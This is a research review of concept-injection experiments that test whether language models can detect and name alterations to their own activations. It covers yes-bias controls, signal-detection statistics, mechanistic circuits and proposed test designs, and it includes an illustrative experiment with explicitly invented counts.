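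The answers could have become more sensitive without the network getting better at detecting injections. When the researchers converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities, the difference between injected and sham trials was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and then shrank. Part of the signal may already have been in the network, and the document may have let more of it reach the answer.

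The control questions give mixed support. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, and by up to 8 points on matters of opinion or definition, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The change reached 25.8 points on four questions that the model found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, the probability changed more on these four than on the question about injection. All four come from Lindsey's list of 20 questions. Opus 4.1 may not find them confusing, but an average over that list could hide a shift confined to uncertain answers.

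With the explanatory document, answers to the question about injection shifted by 39.1 points, more than for any of the controls. Random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised "yes" by 0.24 points on average across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. The effect therefore doesn't come from just any disturbance of that size, but concept vectors in particular may still make the model less sure of its answers.

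When the prompt asked only whether a concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% to 84%, where 50% is chance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that a model could answer this question from the concept's direct effect, without detecting the injection.

Llama-70B scored 75% without the document and 38% with it. The document led the model to report injections on almost every sham trial, and a real injection then made it less likely to say "yes". Neither a general push towards "yes" nor ordinary detection can explain this.

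### A push towards uncertainty

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on experiments with 14 open models, proposes that injection weakens whatever answer the model would otherwise have given, so a confident "no" moves towards "yes" and vice versa.

The post measures this as the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Logits are the scores a model computes for each token before converting them into probabilities. The post uses them because a large change in logits can produce only a tiny change in probability. Suppose injection raises the difference by 4. A 12% probability of "yes" will rise to 88%, but a 0.01% probability will rise to only about 0.5%, and a researcher who counts answers will probably see no change. Lindsey's unrelated questions could have failed to reveal a shift of this kind, and so could the obvious questions in *Latent Introspection*.

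For each model, the post compares the shift towards "yes" on a question about injected thoughts with the shift on unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The average difference was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.16. That interval is too narrow to apply to models in general, because the difference varied widely among the 14 models tested, from +4.14 for one with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion. An interval for models in general would have to extend at least 1 on either side of the average. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular model. However, unrelated questions often shifted as much as the question about injected thoughts, or more, so a shift towards "yes" is not enough to establish detection.

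A more direct test in the post reverses the questions. Models are asked whether this was a control trial without an injection, and whether the Earth is round. A general push towards "yes" should strengthen the "yes" to the question about the Earth, while a push towards uncertainty should weaken it. Several models moved towards "no", but others did not, and one with 14 billion parameters became more likely to say that an injected trial was a control. The pattern was clearer across individual questions, where stronger initial preferences for either answer tended to shrink more.

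This could explain why "yes" became less likely in Llama-70B, which started at 97%. It fits Qwen-32B less well. In logits, injection moved Qwen's answer from about −6.2 to −5.8 without the document and from −4.8 to −0.4 with it. If the starting point alone determined the shift, the answer without the document, which was the more confident "no", should have moved at least as far as the other, but it barely moved. Another document, a poetic text about attention, raised Qwen's probability of "yes" to 47% without an injection. Injection then lowered that probability, although an answer so close to 50% should hardly have changed. These comparisons are rough, because an average probability can hide large differences between concepts.

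In another test in the post, models were asked about one concept while a different one was injected. No model answered "yes" significantly more often when the concepts matched than when they differed. This counts against the idea that the models can identify the injected concept, but not against the idea that they can detect an injection.

A *Latent Introspection* researcher objects in a comment on the post that its experiment keeps the vector active while the model answers, which adds noise and makes the concept's name more likely. The *Latent Introspection* experiment removes the vector before the model answers. The objection is strong when the model has to name the concept, but weaker for yes-or-no answers, because what the model stored from earlier in the conversation is still altered and could also make it less certain.

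### A control with two opposite interpretations

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, ran a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They compared the shift towards "yes" on a question about injected thoughts with the shift on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The two shifts correlated at 0.999 and differed by an average of −0.006 logits. They conclude that a general bias towards "yes" explains the model's apparent detections.

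In an appendix to the same paper, Hahami and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They describe a control that asks whether the model believes 1 + 1 = 3, with different layers and strengths, and report the same correlation of 0.999 and the same figure of −0.006. But here −0.006 is the average shift on the control question itself, which they say rules out a general bias.

A correlation alone can't show whether there is a general bias, because it doesn't measure the size of the two shifts. If the shift on the control question were always one hundredth of the shift on the injection question, the correlation would be perfect but there would be almost no general bias. According to the main text, however, the two shifts were equal at every setting. The control therefore moves whenever the "detection" does, which suggests a bias instead of excluding one. Two experiments with different questions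 and settings are also unlikely to give identical figures, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The main text is more detailed and consistent, but its control can't distinguish a push towards "yes" from a push towards uncertainty, because all the correct answers are "no".

Hahami and colleagues therefore switched to questions that don't involve "yes" or "no". In one task, they inject a vector into one of several sentences and ask the model for the number of that sentence. With five sentences, where chance is 20%, Llama-8B was right about 88% of the time at its best setting. A 3-billion-parameter model reached about 65% at its best setting, and a 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance at any setting. Averaged over all settings with ten sentences, where chance is 10%, Llama-8B was right 16.8% of the time.

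Training on this task raised the smallest model's average from 9.6% to 60.6%. Its average also rose from 30.2% to 52.2% on a second task, judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The researchers report that the ability carried over to this second task, but chance there is 50%, so the average rose only from below chance to about chance.

### Eight open models whose answers stayed at chance

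*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (OWMI; Ferrara, 2026) reports the largest negative result, covering eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model processed a question from a standard benchmark, Ferrara altered its activations, for example by setting some of them to zero, and then asked the model whether its computation had changed. For comparison, Ferrara included sham trials, trials with a random disturbance, and an observer that saw only the text.

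Across 11,216 pairs of intervention and sham trials, the models' answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. A result that is not significantly different from chance can still leave room for a sizeable effect, so Ferrara also ran an equivalence test, which put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points (an AUROC below 0.5015).

Two checks show that the intervention was detectable. Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report such interventions, and it classified all 100 intervention trials and all 100 sham trials correctly, even though the intervention directions were not in its training. Its d′ of 5.15 is the highest that the correction for extreme rates allows with this many trials. Probes trained on the activations of two ordinary models identified interventions with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy at the altered layer. Probes at later layers made no errors on 48 test cases.

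The equivalence test has a narrower scope than it seems. All 11,216 pairs come from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The other six contributed between 10 and 88 pairs each in a smaller comparison. In that comparison, Qwen never reported a change, and Mistral reported one on 95% of intervention trials and 90% of sham trials. Answers that hardly vary can't separate the two kinds of trial, however much the network registers. For yes-or-no answers,

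AUROC = ½(1 + H − F)

Lindsey's result for Opus 4.1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60. Qwen-32B in *Latent Introspection* would score about 0.70 with the document and 0.5005 without it, which is well inside Ferrara's bound. The test therefore sets a limit on how informative the models' answers are under one prompt, though their answers might be more informative under another.

In one example from Ferrara's data, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change on all 190 trials with a usable answer, but its confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham. Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. Although this was the largest of eight such estimates and was not corrected for that selection, its 95% interval (0.572 to 0.723) is well above chance. The model could have some sensitivity to the intervention but too strict a criterion to report a change.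 The intervention might also make the model less confident in general, in which case its confidence in unrelated answers should fall too.

The random disturbances complicate the null result further. Seven of the eight models reported a change more often after a random disturbance than after the intended intervention. GLM-4-9B did so on 38% of random trials, compared with 7% of intervention trials and 5% of sham trials. Measured against the sham trials, the 38% rate gives a d′ of about 1.4, not far below the estimate for Opus 4.1. Ferrara takes the overall pattern to mean that the models respond to disturbance rather than to what was altered, and notes that these rates do not come from matched pairs. The rates could also reflect a greater inclination to say "yes". But they show that "no better than chance" applies to the intended interventions, not to every change in the activations.

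Unusable answers are another weakness. They were somewhat more common after interventions than after shams, and two models gave them on about 80% or more of their trials. When Ferrara counted unusable answers as reporting no change, the combined d′ for the 11,216 pairs fell from 0.004 to −0.122. Neither value suggests that the models detected anything, but the scoring decision affected d′ much more than the interventions did.

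Further measurements on three of the models covered other layers and other parts of the network, and the answers stayed near chance. None of these models has more than 15 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones such as Opus 4.1. Ferrara's methods also differed from those of the positive studies. Ferrara mostly removed or altered activations without adding a recognisable concept, and used one fixed set of instructions, whereas changing the prompt in another study raised Qwen-32B's accuracy from 50% to 84%. Hahami and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model could locate an injection when it didn't have to answer yes or no.

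Larger models can show the bias too. The largest model in *Introspection or entropy?*, with 235 billion parameters, became less sure of obvious facts. For Claude, the only data are counts of "yes" answers to the unrelated questions. Measuring the logits would show whether injection shifts those answers too, but outsiders can't do this because they have no access to Claude's activations.

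## When a model does notice a change, what is it noticing?

Volunteers in a drug trial can often guess whether they received the drug or a placebo. Someone who feels strange after taking the pill has noticed a change, but an oncoming cold could cause the same feeling. It is harder to tell that the pill is responsible, and harder still to tell which drug it contained.

A model in a concept injection experiment may correctly answer "yes" because it notices something unusual, notices that something has changed its own activations, or identifies the change. Comparing injected trials with sham trials can't separate the first two, because the unusual trials are exactly the ones with an intervention.

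### Detecting "bread" and guessing "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald distinguished detecting an injection from knowing its content. Using Lindsey's prompt, they injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9% of trials and Llama on 31.7%. But Qwen named the right concept on at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and Llama on at most 12.9%.

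Neither model reported an injection on a sham trial. There were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% is hard to exclude for Qwen. The detection rates also leave out garbled and off-topic answers, which strong injections often produced. (Elsewhere in the paper, the highest rate for what seems to be the same Qwen condition is 36.6%.)

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen seems to treat it as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name a word. But Llama gives it only 0.01% for the same request, so this can't be the whole explanation. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

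Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning the models detect that something has happened and then make up what it was. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do much the same when they explain their own behaviour.

Lederman and Mahowald reason that if detection were sensitive to content, wrong guesses would be related to the injected concept. This part of their argument is weaker than it looks, because they told the grading model to be very lenient and accept any associated concept, such as "weather" for "lightning". A related guess would rarely have counted as wrong, so it isn't surprising that the wrong guesses were unrelated. The low rate of correct answers under such lenient grading is better evidence that detection isn't sensitive to content.

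Another experiment replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the concept itself, for example "Bread". On sham trials, this odd reply alone never led the models to report an injection. On injected trials, it helped them name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Qwen's largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection, and Llama's were 9.3 and 7.8. Seeing the word would be expected to help with naming, but the result still suggests that models use such clues to identify the injected concept when they don't otherwise know it.

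Naming the concept also depends more on the injection continuing than detection does. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the concept less often if the injection had been in the later layers. Correct names also appeared late in the answer. The claim to have detected something was often clear from the first token, while wrong guesses came about 12 words in and correct ones between 15 and 43 words in, depending on the layer. The right word may therefore appear only because the vector has had time to push the model towards it.

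### Whose thought is it?

To notice a change in its own state, a model also has to connect the irregularity with itself. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by injecting a concept into a model while it read a conversation between a researcher and a different model, then asking it whether the other model had received an injected thought. The model had no evidence about the other model's state, yet for many choices of injection layer it answered "yes" about as often as when the question was about itself.

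Further questions kept the framing of the experiment but replaced the injection with something absurd. At one layer and strength, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials that it had hands it could feel, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same layer, it reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims. Lederman and Mahowald take the difference as evidence of some introspection beyond a bias towards answering "yes".

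In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald inferred that the models had direct access to their own states, because at some layers the models reported injections in themselves much more often than in the other model. They have since lost confidence in this reading, because the question about the other model came with a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, its reports fell to about the same level as its reports about the other model. When they asked it about another model in a short prompt, "yes" answers became much more common, though often still less common than when they asked Qwen about itself. Prompt length therefore explains much of the original gap, and the rest is weak evidence that Qwen registers the injection as its own.

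All of this would make sense if an injection produced a signal that something is off, without indicating what or where. Such a signal could make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question about strange events, with the largest increase for the question that fits best.

### Telling where an injection is and how strong it is

Some tasks need more than a general sense that something has changed. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B can compare the strengths of two injections. They injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which sentence had the stronger injected thought. Then they swapped the strengths and asked again. They also corrected for any preference the model had for one answer when there was no injection.

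With injections at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths of 2 and 6, where chance is 50%. With injections at layers 15 to 30, it averaged 47%. When the model looked for the one altered sentence among ten, accuracy reached 88%, again only for injections in early layers. Hahami and colleagues think the network needs enough remaining layers to process the signal before it fades.

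A push towards "yes" can't produce these results. But the tasks don't require the model to identify the concept it received, or to detect that anyone altered its activations. A network gives some parts of its input more weight than others, and a strongly altered sentence may simply get more weight. The model could then name whichever sentence stands out. The results show that Llama's answers can depend on the size and location of a disturbance, but so could the output of a fairly simple anomaly detector.

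### An obsession that comes from the prompt

If a model detects only that something stands out, it should confuse injections with other causes of an unusual state. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which they didn't alter the activations. Instead, they started the prompt with twenty sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with a topic, such as sushi, and had to bring it up in every response.

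In one version, the model could only say whether or not there had been an injection. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on none of the sham trials, 11% of the injected trials and 48% of the trials with an obsessive prompt. Writing about a topic in the prompt therefore led Gemma to report an injection much more often than an actual injection did. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections better, but they also labelled obsessive prompts as injections.

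The available answers could partly explain this result, since a model that recognised the manipulation in the prompt had no way to report it. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers to one wording of the question.

| What the experimenters did | "No intervention" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
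|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Added an obsessive prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After an injection, the model chose the two kinds of intervention almost equally often. With the other main wording, it performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen3-32B favoured "no intervention". Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the usual test may come from a general sensitivity to irregularity.

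The table shows some discrimination, since Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after an obsessive prompt. Most of this difference arises because Llama reported an intervention of any kind on 78% of injected trials but only 45% of trials with an obsessive prompt. When it reported one, it called it an injection 52% of the time on injected trials and 38% of the time on obsessive-prompt trials. That gap is small, given how widely the results varied between concepts. An alarm that responds more strongly to injections than to obsessive prompts would produce a similar table.

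The test also places the obsessive sentences right before the question, so a model could identify these trials just by reading them. A model that fails to do so handles the task badly, but it doesn't necessarily lack access to its own states. Llama-3.1-70B did best when the injection came at layer 2, near the start of the network, whereas in Lindsey's experiments Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through.

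A more basic objection is that a model could monitor its state without knowing where that state came from. People often notice a tune going through their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning. Similarly, a model might represent the content of its state correctly without knowing whether a prompt or an injection caused it. Singh and colleagues accept this, and also that a model could learn to distinguish the two causes by some telltale sign without monitoring anything. They claim only that nothing in the models' reports shows that those reports track interventions on the activations. The experiment supports this claim. It also favours the explanation that models have a simple anomaly detector, but doesn't prove that they have nothing more.

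### The features that say "no"

Because different processes could produce the same answers, researchers have started to look inside the network. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma-3-27B detects injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39% of the injections with no false alarms. To find which parts of the network mattered, they used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate part of a layer and split its work into many simpler features. Each feature responds to something fairly specific, such as text about geology.

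Two groups of features turned out to matter. "Gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "no" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers", most common just after the injected layer, become more active as an injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates:

injection → evidence carriers become more active → gates become less active → "no" loses its advantage

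When Macar and colleagues reset the gates on injected trials to their normal activity, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model reported injections on up to 25.1% of those trials. Switching off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them is essential.

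One rival explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes "yes" more likely. Macar and colleagues tested this with pairs of concepts, A and B, by injecting A − B and then B − A. These vectors are exact opposites, so if detection depended on a single direction, at most one of them could trigger it. Both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of cases when the pair consisted of concepts that the model usually detected, and in 3.2% when it consisted of concepts that the model usually missed.

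The circuit could also explain the guesses of "apple". Some evidence carriers are specific to a concept, such as geological terms for "granite", but they all act on the same gates, so much of the information about content is lost before the model answers yes or no. The model uses largely different parts of the network to name the concept. When the experimenters began its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about", it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates reduced this only to 46.2%.

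This is some of the best evidence that detection has its own mechanism. Macar and colleagues rule out the size of the vector as an explanation, so the mechanism is more complicated than a check for large activations. They describe it as genuine anomaly detection, which seems right, but the circuit could detect anomalies without representing the activations as the model's own or as altered by someone.

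It is also unclear how specific the gates are. Many of them respond to text in or just before negative answers to questions. If they also help the model answer "no" to unrelated questions, an injection that suppresses them should make those answers less certain too. Lederman and Mahowald's results are evidence against that, at least in the models they tested. When Qwen and Llama denied an injection, "yes" was still far more likely in the middle layers than on sham trials. On unrelated questions, injections mostly made "yes" less likely in those layers.

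The ability seems to come from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. Macar and colleagues also tested successive versions of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. It could not tell injected from sham trials after training to imitate example answers, but it could after training on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The topic of these pairs mattered little, and removing any one topic left the ability intact. The training may have taught the model to reliably answer "no" unless an irregularity is strong enough to override that answer, without teaching it anything about its own states.

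Models also seem to register more injections than they report. Removing a model's trained tendency to refuse requests made it report injections more often. Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial. This raised detection by 74.7 percentage points for 100 concepts outside the training set, without causing false alarms.

### Whether something changed, and where

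Transcoders only approximate a network, and free-form answers need a grader. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They listed ten labelled words, injected a concept into one of them or into none, and asked the model for the label of the altered word or "none". They took the answer from the model's scores for the first token, so the model had no text of its own to use as a clue.

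They then studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token's position to another's. In each model they found 32 "gate heads", about 3% to 4% of all heads, that influence whether the model reports a change. These heads help to produce a report, unlike the gate features in Gemma, which suppress it. The table shows the effect of resetting the gate heads to the values they have without an injection.

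| Model | Named the altered word | "None" without injection | "None" after injection | "None" after injection, gate heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 38% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 25% | 61% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% | 24% | 81% |

One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the word the model names. Zou and colleagues took the gate heads' values from an injection into one word and the router heads' values from an injection into another. The models named the router heads' word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word on only 3% to 5%. But when the gate heads had their normal values, supplying the router heads with a location didn't restore most of the reports.

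Zou and colleagues see this as indirect evidence for the metacognitive representation that Lindsey requires, because the network processes information about the change before expressing it and doesn't translate it directly into a label. They also think anomaly detection could be the first step in introspection rather than an alternative to it. The network does separate detecting a change from identifying it, but so does a burglar alarm that shows which window is open. One part of the alarm triggers the sound and another displays the window, and neither represents the alarm's own states.

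Their experiment with random vectors is more informative because it rules out a mechanism that responds to any large disturbance. When they injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors, the models reported a change about as often as they did without an injection (3.4% against 3.3% for Qwen). Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism responds to what they inject, not just to the fact that they inject something.

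The comparison with random directions doesn't rule out every anomaly detector. A random direction may have little effect because later layers hardly use it, so a detector that responds only to unusual combinations of meaningful features wouldn't respond to it either. The comparison is also uneven, because Zou and colleagues searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that each model located best but didn't select the random directions this way. Some of the difference could come from that selection.

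The injections were also three to six times as large as the word's existing activations and came in the first few layers, so they nearly replaced the word's representation. But an unusual word in the text doesn't have the same effect. When Zou and colleagues replaced a word with the concept's name and injected nothing, the models picked out the replaced word on at most about 11% of trials. So the models were responding to something that ordinary text doesn't produce, though they may not have recognised it as an intervention.

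### Concepts that are ready to be put into words

Whether a model can identify what was injected depends on whether that content can reach its words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) studies this question more generally. It starts from the fact that people have access to only some of what happens in their brains. They can describe that part, control it and reason with it, while other processes, such as adjusting their posture, go on without their noticing.

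*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have a similar division. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the paper's method, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to express. In the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache place these concepts in a band of intermediate layers.

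The name comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many brain processes at once. But information can be available to a model without the model monitoring it, as in Lindsey's example of a model that says "love" on impulse. This work is therefore relevant mainly to how a model could name an injected concept, and much less to how it could notice that someone had injected it.

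An experiment could test whether models name injected concepts correctly when the lens shows they are ready for expression, and say "apple" when it doesn't. If so, that would explain much of the gap between detection and naming. In a related result using a simpler measure, Macar and colleagues found that concept vectors resembling the ones Gemma detects well also tended to convert more easily into the concept's own word, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Detection and naming may therefore work better for some of the same concepts, even though they rely on largely different parts of the network.

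### How far the results generalise

Almost all of these results come from models whose weights anyone can download, and the most detailed from models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The results also depend on the wording of the question. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, for example, Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result with one wording but not the other.

Outsiders can't repeat that experiment on Claude. Anyone can give Claude an obsessive prompt and ask whether it detects an injected thought, but only Anthropic can compare the answer with what Claude says after a real injection.

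## How should a test of model introspection be built?

The following design is an illustration with invented counts. Its purpose is to find out whether an open model can tell when researchers have altered its activations. On each trial, the model writes a short answer to an ordinary task, such as describing a kitchen. While it writes, the researchers do one of four things, 500 times each:

- inject a concept vector,
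- do nothing (a sham trial),
- add a random vector that disrupts the model's output as much as the concept vector does,
- leave the activations alone, but tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with the concept.

The experimenters then stop any injection and ask the model whether someone altered its activations during its previous answer. The model answers yes or no and reports whether it is sure.

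| What the researchers did | "Yes" answers out of 500 | d′ for telling injected trials from these |
|---|---|---|
| Injected a concept | 300 (60%) | |
| Nothing | 100 (20%) | 1.09 |
| Added a matched random vector | 150 (30%) | 0.78 |
| Described an obsession in the prompt | 225 (45%) | 0.38 |

For injected and sham trials,

d′ = z(60%) − z(20%) = 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09

c = −½(0.25 − 0.84) ≈ 0.3

The model is moderately sensitive to injections and leans slightly towards "no".

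### What each comparison excludes

Sham trials rule out a habit of saying yes, but not the possibility that injection itself makes "yes" more likely. To check for this, researchers also need to ask unrelated questions during injections, including some whose answers the model isn't sure of.

Random vectors show how much of the effect comes from disruption alone. They should match the concept vector in their effect on the model's output as well as in length, because later layers hardly use most random directions. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether three open models can report a "pain" vector that other researchers had derived from sentences about pain. Ferrara measured how much this vector changed next-word probabilities, then rescaled the random vectors until their average effect was within 3% of that. In the invented data, random vectors raise the share of "yes"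 answers from 20% to 30%, so disruption explains only part of the effect.

The prompt about an obsession, which follows Singh and colleagues, tests whether the model responds to anything unusual. With this prompt, d′ falls to 0.38, so the model often mistakes a strange prompt for an injection. A low d′ would not rule out that the model monitors its own state, because it could detect a state without knowing the source. A high d′ would not establish monitoring either, since the model could tell the two cases apart by reading the prompt.

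The test needs an observer because the injected concept may show in the model's written answer. Suppose a second copy of the model reads the same conversations without any injection, and says yes on 125 of the 500 injected trials and 100 of the 500 sham trials. Its d′ is 0.17, so clues in the text can account for little of the first model's d′ of 1.09. But the result depends on how the observer is questioned. When Ferrara gave models their own altered answers without injecting the vector and asked whether anything had changed in them, the models named pain in 5 of 1,800 trials at the highest strength. When Ferrara instead asked unaltered models about the emotional tone of such answers, as if somebody else had written them, they recognised pain in 15% to 79% of trials, depending on the model. The self-report should have to be more accurate than the stronger of these observers.

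Finally, the researchers train a copy of the model to report injections and test it on new concepts. If the copy answers yes on 490 injected trials and 5 sham trials, its d′ is 4.4. This would show that the procedure can register accurate reports, but not that the original model can introspect. A failure by the original model would then be evidence that it cannot accurately report injections.

Ferrara's study is close to this design, and its main result is negative. Across three wordings and four injection strengths, the two smaller models almost never named the injected pain, and did so no more often than the altered text alone would explain. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named it in 2,880 trials. Yet a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy just before the report, and trained copies of all three models reported the injected emotions correctly on new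 tasks.

### Accuracy is not insight

The confidence ratings allow a separate calculation.

| Trials | "Yes", sure | "Yes", unsure | "No", unsure | "No", sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 150 | 150 | 95 | 105 |
| Sham | 35 | 65 | 130 | 270 |

The model is sure of 50% of its correct "yes" answers and 35% of its wrong ones. For "no" answers, the figures are 67.5% and 52.5%. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1.09 who was sure of half of its correct "yes" answers would be sure of only 26% of its wrong ones, so this model's confidence is less informative than its detection would allow. Its ratings are about what one would expect from an ideal observer with a d′ of 0.66:

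M-ratio = 0.66 / 1.09 ≈ 0.6

In heartbeat research terms, d′ for detecting injections corresponds to accuracy, and meta-d′ for the same task corresponds to insight into that accuracy. A high M-ratio therefore can't substitute for a high d′, as two more invented models show.

| Model | d′ | meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| Barely detects injections, but has ideal confidence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
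| Detects nearly all injections, but is always sure | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

With a neutral criterion, the model with the perfect M-ratio would be right on only 56% of trials. The model with an M-ratio of zero would be much more useful for detecting injections. Researchers would also struggle to measure the weak detector's M-ratio, because the ratio is unstable when d′ is well below 1.

The two measures are easy to confuse because which response counts as the self-report depends on the experiment. When a model answers a geography question and rates its confidence, the answer is about the world and only the rating is about the model. In an injection experiment, the "yes" or "no" is already a report about the model's state, and the rating is a judgement about that report. A good M-ratio for geography therefore doesn't measure whether the model can detect an injection.

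Ferrara proposes another ratio, also modelled on the M-ratio, which divides how far the model's reports exceed chance accuracy by how far a probe does. In the invented example, the model's yes-or-no answers are right 70% of the time, and chance is 50%. If a probe is right 95% of the time, the ratio is (70 − 50)/(95 − 50), or 0.44. This estimates how much of the information that a simple probe can find reaches the model's answers. It doesn't measure whether the model knows which of its answers are right.

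### Asking which of two passages changed

A forced choice greatly reduces the effect of a leaning towards "yes" or "no". The model reads two passages, A and B, while the researchers inject a vector into one of them, and then it has to say which one they altered. Suppose it answers "A" on 430 of 500 trials when they altered A, and on 160 of 500 when they altered B. It has a preference for "A", but d′ takes this into account:

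d′ = [z(86%) − z(32%)] / √2 = (1.08 + 0.47) / 1.41 ≈ 1.1

The √2 is there because the model can compare evidence from two passages, which is easier than judging one passage alone. At the same sensitivity, the share of correct answers rises from 70% to 77%.

The gain is much larger for a very cautious model, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which got about 60% right in Lindsey's experiment. With its estimated d′ of 1.76 and no preference between A and B, it should get about 89% right in a forced choice.

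Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, gave this kind of task to eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They altered the activations for one of two sentences, either by setting some to zero at random or by adding random noise, rather than injecting concepts. All the models could identify the altered sentence with about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100% at some strengths of the alteration.

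Olmo3.1-32B rarely said yes when Fornasiere and colleagues showed it a single sentence and asked whether they had altered it. They compared versions from different stages of training and found that training on preferred answers had made the model more reluctant to say yes when it was unsure, without making it less able to detect changes. Someone who used only the yes-or-no question could have concluded that this training had damaged that ability.

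A vector might also make the model more likely to pick the altered passage, whatever the question is. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore altered one of two sentences and asked a simple question, such as which one was about animals. A model that always picked the altered sentence would be right half of the time, but accuracy stayed at 95% or more over a wide range of vector strengths. At low strengths Olmo tended to answer "neither", so for this model they forced a choice by comparing only the probabilities of "A" and "B".

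Even so, a model may be able to find the right passage without any wider ability to inspect itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine numbered sentences in OLMo 3 32B. Before the model had any training, a probe at the end of the prompt could identify the altered sentence 37% of the time, when chance was 11%. The architecture alone therefore carries some information about the location forward, and a trained model that reports the location could be using just that information. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on which layer received the injection. At the same relative strength, it was 90% for the first layer and 38% for a layer slightly further on, so a poor result at one layer doesn't show that a model can't do the task.

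A forced choice reveals that something has changed, so researchers still need the yes-or-no question to test whether a model would detect a change at all. The forced choice is better for measuring the M-ratio, however, because the evidence is more likely to vary equally for A and B than for injected and sham trials.

### How many trials are enough

The uncertainty of d′ follows from the two rates and the number of trials n of each kind:

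SE² = H(1 − H) / [n · φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n · φ(z(F))²]

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With 500 trials of each kind, the 95% interval for the invented model runs from 0.93 to 1.26. With 50 of each, it would run from 0.57 to 1.62. A simulation by Ferrara, based on data from real models, gives similar results, with an expected interval width of 2.9 for 8 questions, 1.2 for 32 and 0.46 for 256.

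Language models make it cheap to collect more trials, but many of these may be near copies of each other. If a model always detects "volcanoes" and never detects "dust", testing each concept ten times gives little more information than testing it once. The effective number of trials is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1) · r]

where m is the number of trials per concept and r is the correlation between trials with the same concept. If 500 trials consist of 50 concepts with ten trials each, and r is 0.3, they are worth only about 135 independent trials. Researchers should therefore prefer new concepts to repetitions, and calculate their intervals by resampling whole concepts.

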